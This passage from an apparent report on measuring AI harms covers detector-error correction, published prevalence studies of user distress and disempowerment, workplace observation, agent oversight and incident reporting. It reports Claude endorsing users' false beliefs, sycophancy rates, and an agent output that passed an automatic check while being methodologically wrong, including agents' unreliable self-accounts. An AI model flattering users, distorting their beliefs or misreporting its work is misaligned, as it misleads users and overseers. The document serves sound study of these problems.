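The supplier can correct the flagged share if it knows how often the detector makes each kind of mistake. Flags come from real cases that the detector catches and from harmless conversations that it gets wrong:

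flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels that a language model assigns.

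But the supplier has to estimate the specificity, and a tiny error in that estimate ruins the result. The next table shows what happens if the supplier assumes a specificity of 99.5% and is slightly wrong. The true prevalence is 0.1% in every row.

| Real specificity | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.4% | 0.69% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| 99.6% | 0.49% | −0.01% |

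An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can double the estimate or push it below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed rate of false alarms. People would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations to measure the specificity to within 0.1 points, and the estimate could still fall anywhere in the table's range.

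Some analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. This biases the results upward, because it raises some estimates that are too low without reducing any that are too high. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that corrected estimates were too high when prevalence was at most 5% and specificity at most 95%, largely because negative values had been set to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also replaces negative values with zero when it estimates how often scientific reviewers make similar points. Its specificity of 96.8% comes from 94 hand-labelled pairs of points, of which GPT-5.4 got three wrong, so one more mistake would have lowered the figure by about one percentage point. A change of that size matters more for a problem with a prevalence of 0.1% than for something common.

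Low sensitivity causes a different problem. With a weak detector, the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets close to zero, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a checker for AI agents that handle transactions caught about a fifth of the known problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. No formula can recover the true prevalence from that batch, and a manager would be wrong to take the empty report as good news.

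### Reading the flags

For rare problems, the supplier would do better to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations, where the law and users' consent allow it. Suppose they read 400 of the 5,895 and find 61 real cases, about 15%. The real cases that the detector caught are then 15% of 0.59%, or 0.09% of all conversations. Dividing by the detector's 90% sensitivity gives a prevalence of 0.1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. The supplier gets a far better estimate from these 400 conversations than from the 19,000 it would need to measure specificity, because the readers count the false alarms directly.

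This method still relies on the detector's sensitivity, which is hard to measure. Only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a real case, so finding missed cases by reading at random would take far too long. The supplier could ask doctors to write realistic cases and count how many the detector flags, though, as in the clinics' seeded test, invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones. An error in the sensitivity matters less, however. If the supplier assumes 90% and the true figure is 80%, the estimate will be only about a ninth too low.

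Both methods need new checks when the conversations change, because specificity depends on what people talk about. Tamkin and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. If the game became twice as popular, the flagged share would rise without any increase in harm, and an estimate that reused last year's specificity would count the extra false flags as real cases.

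### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common three kinds of distress were among ChatGPT users. The company defined each in detail, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and measured how often signs of each appeared in real use.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
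| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The message figure for suicide is broader than the one for users, since it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. On that basis, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

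OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It also says it tolerates some false positives to catch enough real cases. However, it does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors, or say whether it corrected the percentages for false positives. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many of the 560,000 people really showed signs of psychosis or mania.

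The estimated share of users is especially sensitive to false alarms, because people who use ChatGPT more give a detector more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, and a single flag is enough to count a user. Someone with 20 harmless conversations in a week has a 0.2% chance of being counted, which is higher than any of OpenAI's estimates. OpenAI may well have used stricter rules, but it does not explain how it estimated the share of users from messages.

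The figures still show roughly how large the problem could be, and OpenAI was right to publish them. They are less suitable as a baseline because OpenAI says that later measurements may not be directly comparable. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10%, for example, could result from a change in definition.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made responses in these areas 65–80% less likely to fall short of the company's standards. Detector errors affect a comparison between two versions less than they affect a prevalence estimate, if the detector is equally wrong about both versions. But the standards are partly a matter of judgment, and clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

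### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from January 2026, gives much more detail about its methods. It used Clio to look for conversations that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices, and distinguished three forms of this loss. In reality distortion, the user may come to believe something false. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person. In action distortion, the user hands over decisions or actions that should express the user's own values, such as what to write in a break-up message.

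Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They sampled 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each form of disempowerment in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

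Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three severe forms, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. Moderate or severe potential for at least one form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

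The researchers also found signs that the potential for reality distortion had been realised in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), and the potential for action distortion in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

That confidence interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it accounts only for sampling error and not for the model's labelling errors, which could be much larger. For the main ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model matched these 350 ratings exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is decent agreement on a four-level scale, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure the false alarm rate for something this rare.

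The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of the conversations that passed as severe, false alarms could account for the entire figure. Even a test on 50 harmless conversations with no false alarms would only show, by the rule of three, that the false alarm rate was below about 6%. The flags are probably not all wrong, since the cluster summaries describe Claude telling users that their fears of surveillance were "CONFIRMED", and users ending relationships because of conspiracy theories it had endorsed. But a model also wrote those summaries, and the researchers noticed during development that they were not always faithful to the conversations.

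At least one kind of false alarm was common. The researchers wanted the classifier to find users who treated Claude as an authority, such as by calling it "Master", but it also flagged users who demanded that Claude call *them* "Master" or take a similarly submissive role. This was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by role.

The screening causes errors in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This miss rate may not apply to the main sample. The test conversations came from users who had rated a response with a thumbs up or down, and these conversations differ from ordinary traffic. The screening removed 78% of them, but almost 93% of the main sample.

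Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not precise estimates. The difference in rates between conversations about relationships and conversations about software is still large enough to be believable, but the 0.076% figure is better treated as a rough order of magnitude.

### Changes over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations with user ratings. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They applied the same classifier to the whole period, so a change in the classifier can't explain the rise. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

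However, the people who gave ratings may have changed. As models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have had less reason to complain about bad code, which would leave a larger share of ratings on personal conversations. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to a single cause.

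Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, except when they had acted on Claude's advice or judgment and showed signs of regret. A user will probably approve of a conversation that confirmed their false belief. The same weakness in user ratings misled OpenAI when it tested its sycophantic update.

A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, measured sycophancy. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from unique users, so heavy users could not dominate the results. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, according to a passage quoted on Willison's blog (2026). The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic used the findings to train Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic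 half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. These figures do not update the disempowerment estimates, because flattering someone is much more common than severely distorting their view of reality. They are also less vulnerable to false alarms, since a false alarm rate of 0.5% would barely change a figure of 9%, but at a prevalence of 0.076%, false alarms could outnumber real cases.

### What the text cannot show

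Even a perfect detector could use only the text of the conversation. Someone who asks how many painkillers are dangerous may be considering suicide, or may have a toddler who has got into the medicine cupboard. Users can also lie about their reasons or, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, spread a harmful project across several chatbots so that no single company sees enough to recognise its purpose.

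The text also rarely shows what the person did next. A patient might be talked out of taking a medicine by the chatbot but take it anyway, or agree with its advice to keep taking it and then stop. Sharma and colleagues could detect a regretted message only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it, so they consider their figures for realised harm a likely lower bound. False alarms, however, could make the figures too high.

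Finally, even a known harm may have a cause other than the chatbot. OpenAI's 0.15% includes anyone who brought suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, whatever caused them. The chatbot's answers may have made some of these people worse and prompted others to call a friend. A rise in the figure could mean that the chatbot was doing more harm or that more people in distress were turning to it for help. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people with a different version of the chatbot or none at all. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, and interviews in which users explain how the conversations affected them.

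## Observing and interviewing people at work

Logs and transcripts record only what people do inside the software. An observer who spends a shift beside a nurse can also see what she does on paper, on the phone and in the corridor, and can ask her why. The table gives invented examples from the clinics that use the drafting assistant.

| Practice | What the log contains | What the observer sees |
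| --- | --- | --- |
| Workaround | Two drafts for one patient, the first rejected | The assistant handles long messages badly, so the nurse shortens the message and asks again |
| Interruption | A draft approved after 40 seconds | A patient at the desk interrupts twice, and the nurse approves the draft without finding her place again |
| Check outside the software | A draft approved after six seconds | The nurse had already asked the pharmacist at the next desk about the dose |
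| Pressure to agree | A draft approved unchanged | The nurse has doubts, but a doctor tells her the assistant is usually right |
| Dropped task | Nothing | Nurses used to phone frail patients the next day, and stopped when the drafts arrived |

An analyst with only the log would probably worry about the six-second approval rather than the 40-second one, although the nurse who took six seconds was more careful. The phone calls to frail patients aren't in the log, because nurses made them without the assistant. An observer would notice that the calls had stopped only if someone had also watched the clinic before it started using the assistant.

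### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of nurses in Thailand before and after they began using a Google AI system. The system checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

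*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes regular visits to 11 clinics over eight months, during which researchers interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. Before the clinics had the AI, nurses emailed a specialist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks, and usually got an answer one or two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal eye but not to judge how severe the disease was. Several said that doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. These nurses hoped the AI would back them up. An accuracy test would not have revealed this hope, or that a nurse whom doctors already doubt might find it hard to contradict the AI.

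In the clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its designers had made it refuse poor-quality photographs, and the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing the photographs. The system also had to upload each photograph. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but a slow connection let her clinic screen only ten people in two hours.

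A log could have counted the rejected photographs but would not have recorded the dim room or the day's wages that a patient lost by travelling to another clinic. Because of what they saw, the researchers changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

A model can read images as well as a specialist in live use and still cause unnecessary journeys. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It found 91.4% of those cases, while specialists who read the same images found 84.8%.

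Google was studying its own product, but this is less of a concern because the findings were unflattering. The sample of 11 clinics is too small to estimate how many Thai clinics have poor lighting. Even so, a few poorly lit rooms are enough to correct a developer's assumption that nurses can take good photographs wherever they work.

### The Welsh ambulance service

An experiment can show that a tool doesn't help without showing why. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) describes a Danish study of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised cardiac arrests better than dispatchers did, but dispatchers who had its help did not improve significantly. The study measured only how accurately and quickly dispatchers recognised an arrest. The alerts may have come after dispatchers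 had made up their minds, or dispatchers may have learned to ignore alerts because of false alarms, and an observer in the call centre could look for both.

The ASSIST project prepared for the use of the same kind of software, made by the Danish company Corti, in the Welsh Ambulance Service. Call operators miss around a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute's delay before defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. The researchers planned 15 to 20 interviews with people in different jobs, including call operators, paramedics, managers, IT staff and educators. They asked how the AI might change working practices, what training people would need, and how the service should investigate incidents. Three of the seven people who wrote the plan worked for Corti.

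Preston and colleagues reviewed York projects and singled out ASSIST for studying the wider work system. They write that the team used observation as well as interviews, but the plan mentions only interviews, by telephone because of Covid-19, and University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* also mentions only interviews. The Welsh service had not yet deployed the software when University of York's *More than research* described the project's benefits. ASSIST is therefore good evidence about what staff expected and what the service would need, but it can't show what operators do when an alert appears during a call.

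The project organised what people said using the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which divides a work system into six parts, and this method is its most reusable contribution. The table's middle column sorts findings from Wales and Thailand into those parts, and the last column gives a question for an observer at the clinics with the drafting assistant.

| Part of the work system | Example from Wales or Thailand | Question for the clinics |
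| --- | --- | --- |
| Persons | Some callers in Wales speak Welsh | Which nurses feel able to reject a draft? |
| Tasks | Thai nurses screened dozens of patients an hour | What else is the nurse doing between drafts? |
| Tools and technology | The eye system refused dim photographs | Which other screens does she need to check a dose? |
| Organisation | Doctors dismissed nurses' readings | Who decides when a nurse and a doctor disagree about a draft? |
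| Physical environment | Poor light in the screening rooms | Can she read a message without interruption? |
| External environment | Data protection law complicated the use of emergency calls | Do hospitals tell the clinics what happened to a patient? |

Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023) report in *Information governance as a socio-technical process* that data protection negotiations over sharing recorded calls with the developer went on for more than 18 months in the Welsh project. A team that observed only the call operators at work would not have planned for that obstacle.

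Some versions of the model, such as the one in *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, have five parts because they count the environment as one part. The exact number matters little. The list keeps an observer interested in software from writing only about software. *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions* describes researchers who used it this way while observing an intensive care unit.

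### Watching normal work without punishing anyone

Airlines have systematically observed ordinary work since the late 1990s. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer joins a crew on a normal flight and records the threats it meets, the errors it makes and how it deals with them. Crews correct most of their errors before anything goes wrong, so few of these errors would reach an accident report. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) defines the method by ten characteristics. Those listed in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* include voluntary participation, observation by peers, joint sponsorship by management and the union, and anonymous data that is not used to punish crews.

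The U.S. Air Force has turned these promises into specific rules for its own crews. Observers do not record names or flight numbers, crews can refuse to be observed, and audits never take place on training flights or official checks. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a circular, encourages airlines to run audits but does not require them to seek the regulator's approval or share the results with it.

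The clinics could copy most of this. The observer could be a nurse from another site with no say over anyone's pay or promotion, and the lead nurse and a staff representative could announce the study together. Nurses would have good reason to hide their workarounds if the notes might later be used for workplace surveillance. Observers should stay silent unless they see a dangerous reply about to go out, in which case they should speak up at once. The clinics should explain this exception beforehand.

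Even with these promises, people behave differently when someone is watching. The clinics can use the log to estimate by how much. If nurses normally spend a median of 14 seconds on a draft, but 31 seconds when an observer is present and the messages are similar, the clinics shouldn't treat the careful reading they observed as normal. They can put more trust in lapses, because a nurse who skips the medication list in front of a colleague probably also skips it when she is alone. The observer also doesn't change the number of phone calls, the screen layout or the internet speed.

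Refusals can also bias the results, since the nurses with the most to hide may be the ones who decline. The clinics should report how many nurses declined.

### Choosing shifts and knowing when to stop

An observer learns more by choosing shifts that differ than by sampling at random, because a random sample would mostly contain ordinary shifts. At the clinics, she might visit the busiest site, the quietest, one where approvals in the log are unusually quick, and one where nobody expects trouble. At each site she would include a Monday morning, a late evening and a shift with a temporary nurse. She would visit before the assistant arrives, a month later, and again after six months, when the novelty has worn off. Each round of visits should fall at similar times of the week so that she doesn't mistake a quiet Wednesday for an effect of the software.

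The number of shifts the observer needs to watch depends on how common the practices are that she wants to find. Her chance of missing a workaround is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used for rare failures in tests, where p is the share of shifts in which the workaround occurs and n is the number of independent shifts she watches. A workaround that occurs in one shift in five has a 4.4% chance of being missed in 14 shifts, so 14 are enough to find it with about 95% confidence. One that occurs in one shift in 20 would take 59 shifts. She would actually need more shifts than this because shifts with the same nurse resemble each other, and because she deliberately picked unusual ones.

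Small samples are poor at finding rare practices and at measuring how often common ones occur. If the observer sees nurses forward photographs of rashes to a doctor's private phone in three shifts out of 14, the clinics can't conclude that it happens in 21% of all shifts. But the observation is enough to disprove a claim that every clinical decision passes through the assistant. The clinics can then add a field to the log, or ask all the nurses, to find out how often it happens.

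Researchers often say that they stop at "saturation", when more interviews or visits reveal nothing new. Sujan and colleagues note that this rule is often poorly defined, and cite other researchers who consider sample size a practical choice. Their own plan balanced covering a range of jobs against the burden of taking ambulance staff away from their work. Three shifts in a row without a surprise may also feel like saturation, but a workaround that occurs in one shift in five has a 51% chance of not appearing in any of them.

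A sensible plan for the clinics would specify, before the study begins, a minimum number of shifts to observe at each site. After reaching that minimum, the observer could stop once several further visits, including some at difficult times, had produced nothing that would change a claim in the safety case. Her report should give the number of visits and describe the kinds of shift she never saw.

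### Asking people about recent decisions

If an observer asks nurses "Do you check the drafts?", almost all of them will say yes. She gets a more useful answer if she sits with a nurse at the end of a shift, opens four of that day's records and asks what the nurse looked at before acting on each. She might choose two quick approvals, a slow one and a rejection. The nurse can still remember the cases, and the observer can compare parts of her account with the log, such as whether the nurse opened the patient's medication list.

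People also give better reasons afterwards than the ones they acted on, sometimes without knowing it. A nurse may sincerely explain that she approved a draft because the dose looked right, when she had been watching the queue. It helps to also ask about the circumstances, such as who was waiting, what else was open on the screen, and whether anyone had commented on the draft.

The Air Force does not allow interviews after a flight about what happened, which gives crews less to fear but means observers have to infer more. The clinics need to know the reasons, and an interviewer can't discuss a particular record without knowing whose it is. The interviewer can look at the record with the nurse and then leave her name and the case number out of the write-up. This may not be enough to keep her anonymous in a small clinic, and the ASSIST plan warned participants that colleagues might recognise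 them from a quotation.

### Turning notes into findings

After the fieldwork, the researchers code their notes by labeling each passage with what it describes, such as "workaround" or "check outside the software". Raw notes should separate events from opinions. "Opened the medication list for two seconds" is an event, while "checked carelessly" is an opinion, and another observer might think two seconds is enough for a patient who takes one medicine.

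Two people can code the same passages independently to find out how much the results depend on one person's judgment. For example, they might each read 200 passages and decide which ones describe a check outside the software. The percentage of passages they code the same way is a misleading measure of their consistency.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: yes | 20 | 12 |
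| First coder: no | 8 | 160 |

They agree on 180 passages, or 90%. But most passages describe no such check, so two people who answered "no" most of the time would agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder answered "yes" for 16% of passages and the second for 14%. By chance, they would both answer "yes" 0.16 × 0.14 = 2.2% of the time and both answer "no" 0.84 × 0.86 = 72.2% of the time, a total of 74.5%. They actually agreed on 90% of passages, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the second coder had answered "no" to everything, they would still have agreed on 84% of passages, but kappa would be 0.

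A value of 0.61 is respectable, but the coders still disagreed on 20 passages. Perhaps one of them counted a question to a colleague as a check and the other did not. They should review those passages, rewrite the definition, and test it on new passages.

In the ASSIST plan, a single researcher instead did the first round of coding, then discussed the categories with the rest of the team. That suits a study of what worries people, since a worry can matter even if only one person mentions it. If the clinics want to put a count of outside checks into a safety case, they need a second coder. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the two coders read the notes the same way. If the observer had expected carelessness and written down little else, both coders would find carelessness. Sending two observers to a few of the same shifts is a better way to test for that bias. Some facts, such as whether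 the pharmacist was in the building, don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

Finally, the researchers discuss their findings with the staff before finishing the report. Nurses may explain that an apparent shortcut is a rule at their site, or that the observer came in the week when the printer broke. They may also reject a finding because it embarrasses them. The researchers should record these objections, check those they can, and not delete findings just because staff dislike them. The meeting is also a good time to agree on fixes. If nurses skip the medication list because it takes four clicks to open, the supplier can put it next to the draft.

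### How scientists oversee AI agents

A person supervising an AI agent has far more to check than a nurse reviewing a draft, because an agent plans and carries out many steps by itself. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, examines what this supervision involves. It draws on interviews with people who build, use and study agents, and on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

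Passi and Singh do not give the number of interviews or hours of observation, and their three detailed cases all come from this one laboratory. Its members were looking for the agents' mistakes, so people who just want a result would probably find fewer. The cases can't establish how often agents fail, especially because the fieldnotes on the first case date from October 2025 and agents have improved since then. But they show in detail how a competent person can miss a failure.

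The first case concerns auditing, or checking an agent's work after it has finished. The agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Its answers fell within the permitted range, so it would have passed an automatic check, but when the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used data from only one fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If three flies moved at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres a second, for example, the middle fly alone would give the right average of 10, but only by luck.

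Auditing the record of agents' messages takes time. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. They also warn against asking an agent to explain itself afterwards, because its account may be incomplete or wrong.

The second case concerns monitoring, or watching an agent while it works. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But one likely error would barely show in the plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift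 every label by one video frame, and the code will still run.

Passi and Singh conclude from this that builders should show users a few signs that matter for the task, rather than every action the agent takes. The advice is sensible, but the case supports it only indirectly. The laboratory does not watch agents continuously, and the researcher was explaining a plot in a conversation, so nobody was trying to catch the error while an agent was running. Someone still needs to test whether such signs help people intervene in time.

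The third case concerns steering, which means giving an agent instructions and limits before it starts. People in the laboratory disagreed about how much of the method to include in the instructions. If they included too little, the agent had to guess and could guess wrong, but if they included too much, the scientists might do the difficult part themselves, or "smuggle a solution" into the test, as the project's supervisor put it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with short ones, but it unexpectedly used more text, which increased the cost. A good score with detailed instructions may also poorly predict how the agent performs for other scientists, who won't write such instructions.

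Passi and Singh argue that a button for pausing an agent is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and organisations to give supervisors the time, training and authority to act. Their fieldwork most directly supports the need for time and expertise, because it took people who knew how to analyse fly behaviour and who read beyond the final numbers to find the missing flies.

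## Collecting user reports and incidents

Users can report problems that nobody anticipated, which seeded errors, log measures and automatic detectors are not designed to find. The clinics' observer can also discover unanticipated problems, but she sees only a few shifts, while nurses and patients are there for every message.

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. One bug could put a Thai word in the middle of an answer to an English question. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, and few testers would have thought to check for misplaced Thai words. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters.

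The complaints were a much poorer guide to the size of the problem, because counting them could not show how many requests or users were affected. Anthropic at first found them hard to tell apart from the usual grumbling, and opened an investigation only in late August. The investigation showed that another of the bugs had sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

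### Four kinds of report

| Kind | What it contains | Best use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | A thumbs up or down, or a score | Comparing versions of a product | Gives no reason |
| Complaint | A user's or patient's account of what went wrong | Learning about consequences outside the software | The person has to notice the problem and take the trouble to write |
| Staff near-miss report | A serious error that luck or a colleague stopped from causing harm | Finding dangerous errors before anyone is hurt | Staff may fear blame, or fix the error and move on |
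| Public incident database | Published accounts of harm from many AI systems | Learning what has gone wrong elsewhere | Depends on news coverage |

Ratings take the least effort, but people still seldom give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looks at a chat tool for software developers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. Over nine weeks, users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

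Near-miss reports give the clinics information that the log lacks. If a nurse changes "milligrams" to "micrograms" in a draft, the log records a small edit that looks like any other, and only she can explain that it prevented a thousandfold overdose. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that aviation has a mature confidential system for such reports, while practice in healthcare AI is less standardised.

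### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × share of uses with a problem × share of problems that people report

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 drafts, 1% have a problem, and people report 10% of the problems. The clinics get 10 reports. A year later the assistant writes 20,000 drafts, only 0.5% have a problem, and people report 30% of the problems because the clinics have put up posters. The clinics now get 30 reports, three times as many, even though the share of drafts with a problem has halved.

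The clinics can at least count uses from their log. Outsiders usually can't, and they know even less about how many problems go unreported. Hospital records give some idea of how large that number can be. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared reports with 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Reviewers found 498 adverse events (injuries caused by care) in the records. Staff reports, complaints and legal claims together covered only 18, or 3.6%. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the researchers could not match anonymous reports to patients.

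American hospitals did better, but their reporting and surveillance systems still missed half of the harm to hospitalised Medicare patients, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general. Staff often did not think of the event as harm, or said that they did not normally record such events. Because coverage ranges from 3.6% to about 50%, the clinics have no standard multiplier for estimating the total number of incidents from their reports.

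The people who report also differ from those who don't. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' comments on software that writes notes from their conversations with patients. The software covered 50,123 visits to 470 doctors, who sent 467 comments. One doctor sent 151 of them, and 415 doctors sent none. Medication errors made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments, which is a good reason to investigate them, but their share of the software's actual errors could be different. A cluster of comments about sleep medicine seems to have come from one specialist, so the software may be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

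Dissatisfied people may also be more likely to leave a rating. Suppose 95% of patients are satisfied with a reply, and 1% of satisfied patients and 10% of dissatisfied patients rate it. For every 10,000 replies, the clinics get 95 good ratings and 50 bad ones. About a third of the ratings are bad, although only one patient in 20 is dissatisfied. The tenfold difference in response rates is assumed, and is the largest that *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) allows in its main simulation. Ratings can also be too favorable. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people gave a chatbot many perfect scores when asked for a rating, but were more critical when interviewed about the same conversation.

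Many people never learn that they can report problems. A patient who doesn't know that software drafted a nurse's reply will probably blame the nurse, if the patient complains at all.

Public databases have the same problems, and news coverage adds others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known databases. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, mostly from news articles that volunteers submit and editors review. The OECD's monitor had 9,218, which software collects from the news. The monitor can count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart, while a single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover hundreds of people.

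Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase in cases must come from three entries that each cover many people, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company can therefore make a problem appear to grow sharply by publishing an estimate.

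Newspapers also favour sudden, visible harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. None of the accounts came directly from a child. The clinics' medical director can still search the databases for failures to include among the seeded drafts. Few laws require anyone to report AI incidents, so she shouldn't take an absence of entries as a sign of safety.

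### From individual reports to evidence about a group

One patient with a bad reply can't tell whether she was unlucky or belongs to a group that the assistant serves badly. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test for this. It compares a group's share of the reports, r, with its share of all users, s:

r / s = relative risk × relative reporting

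Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports per harm in the group, divided by the same ratio for all users. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its relative reporting is at most b, then its relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

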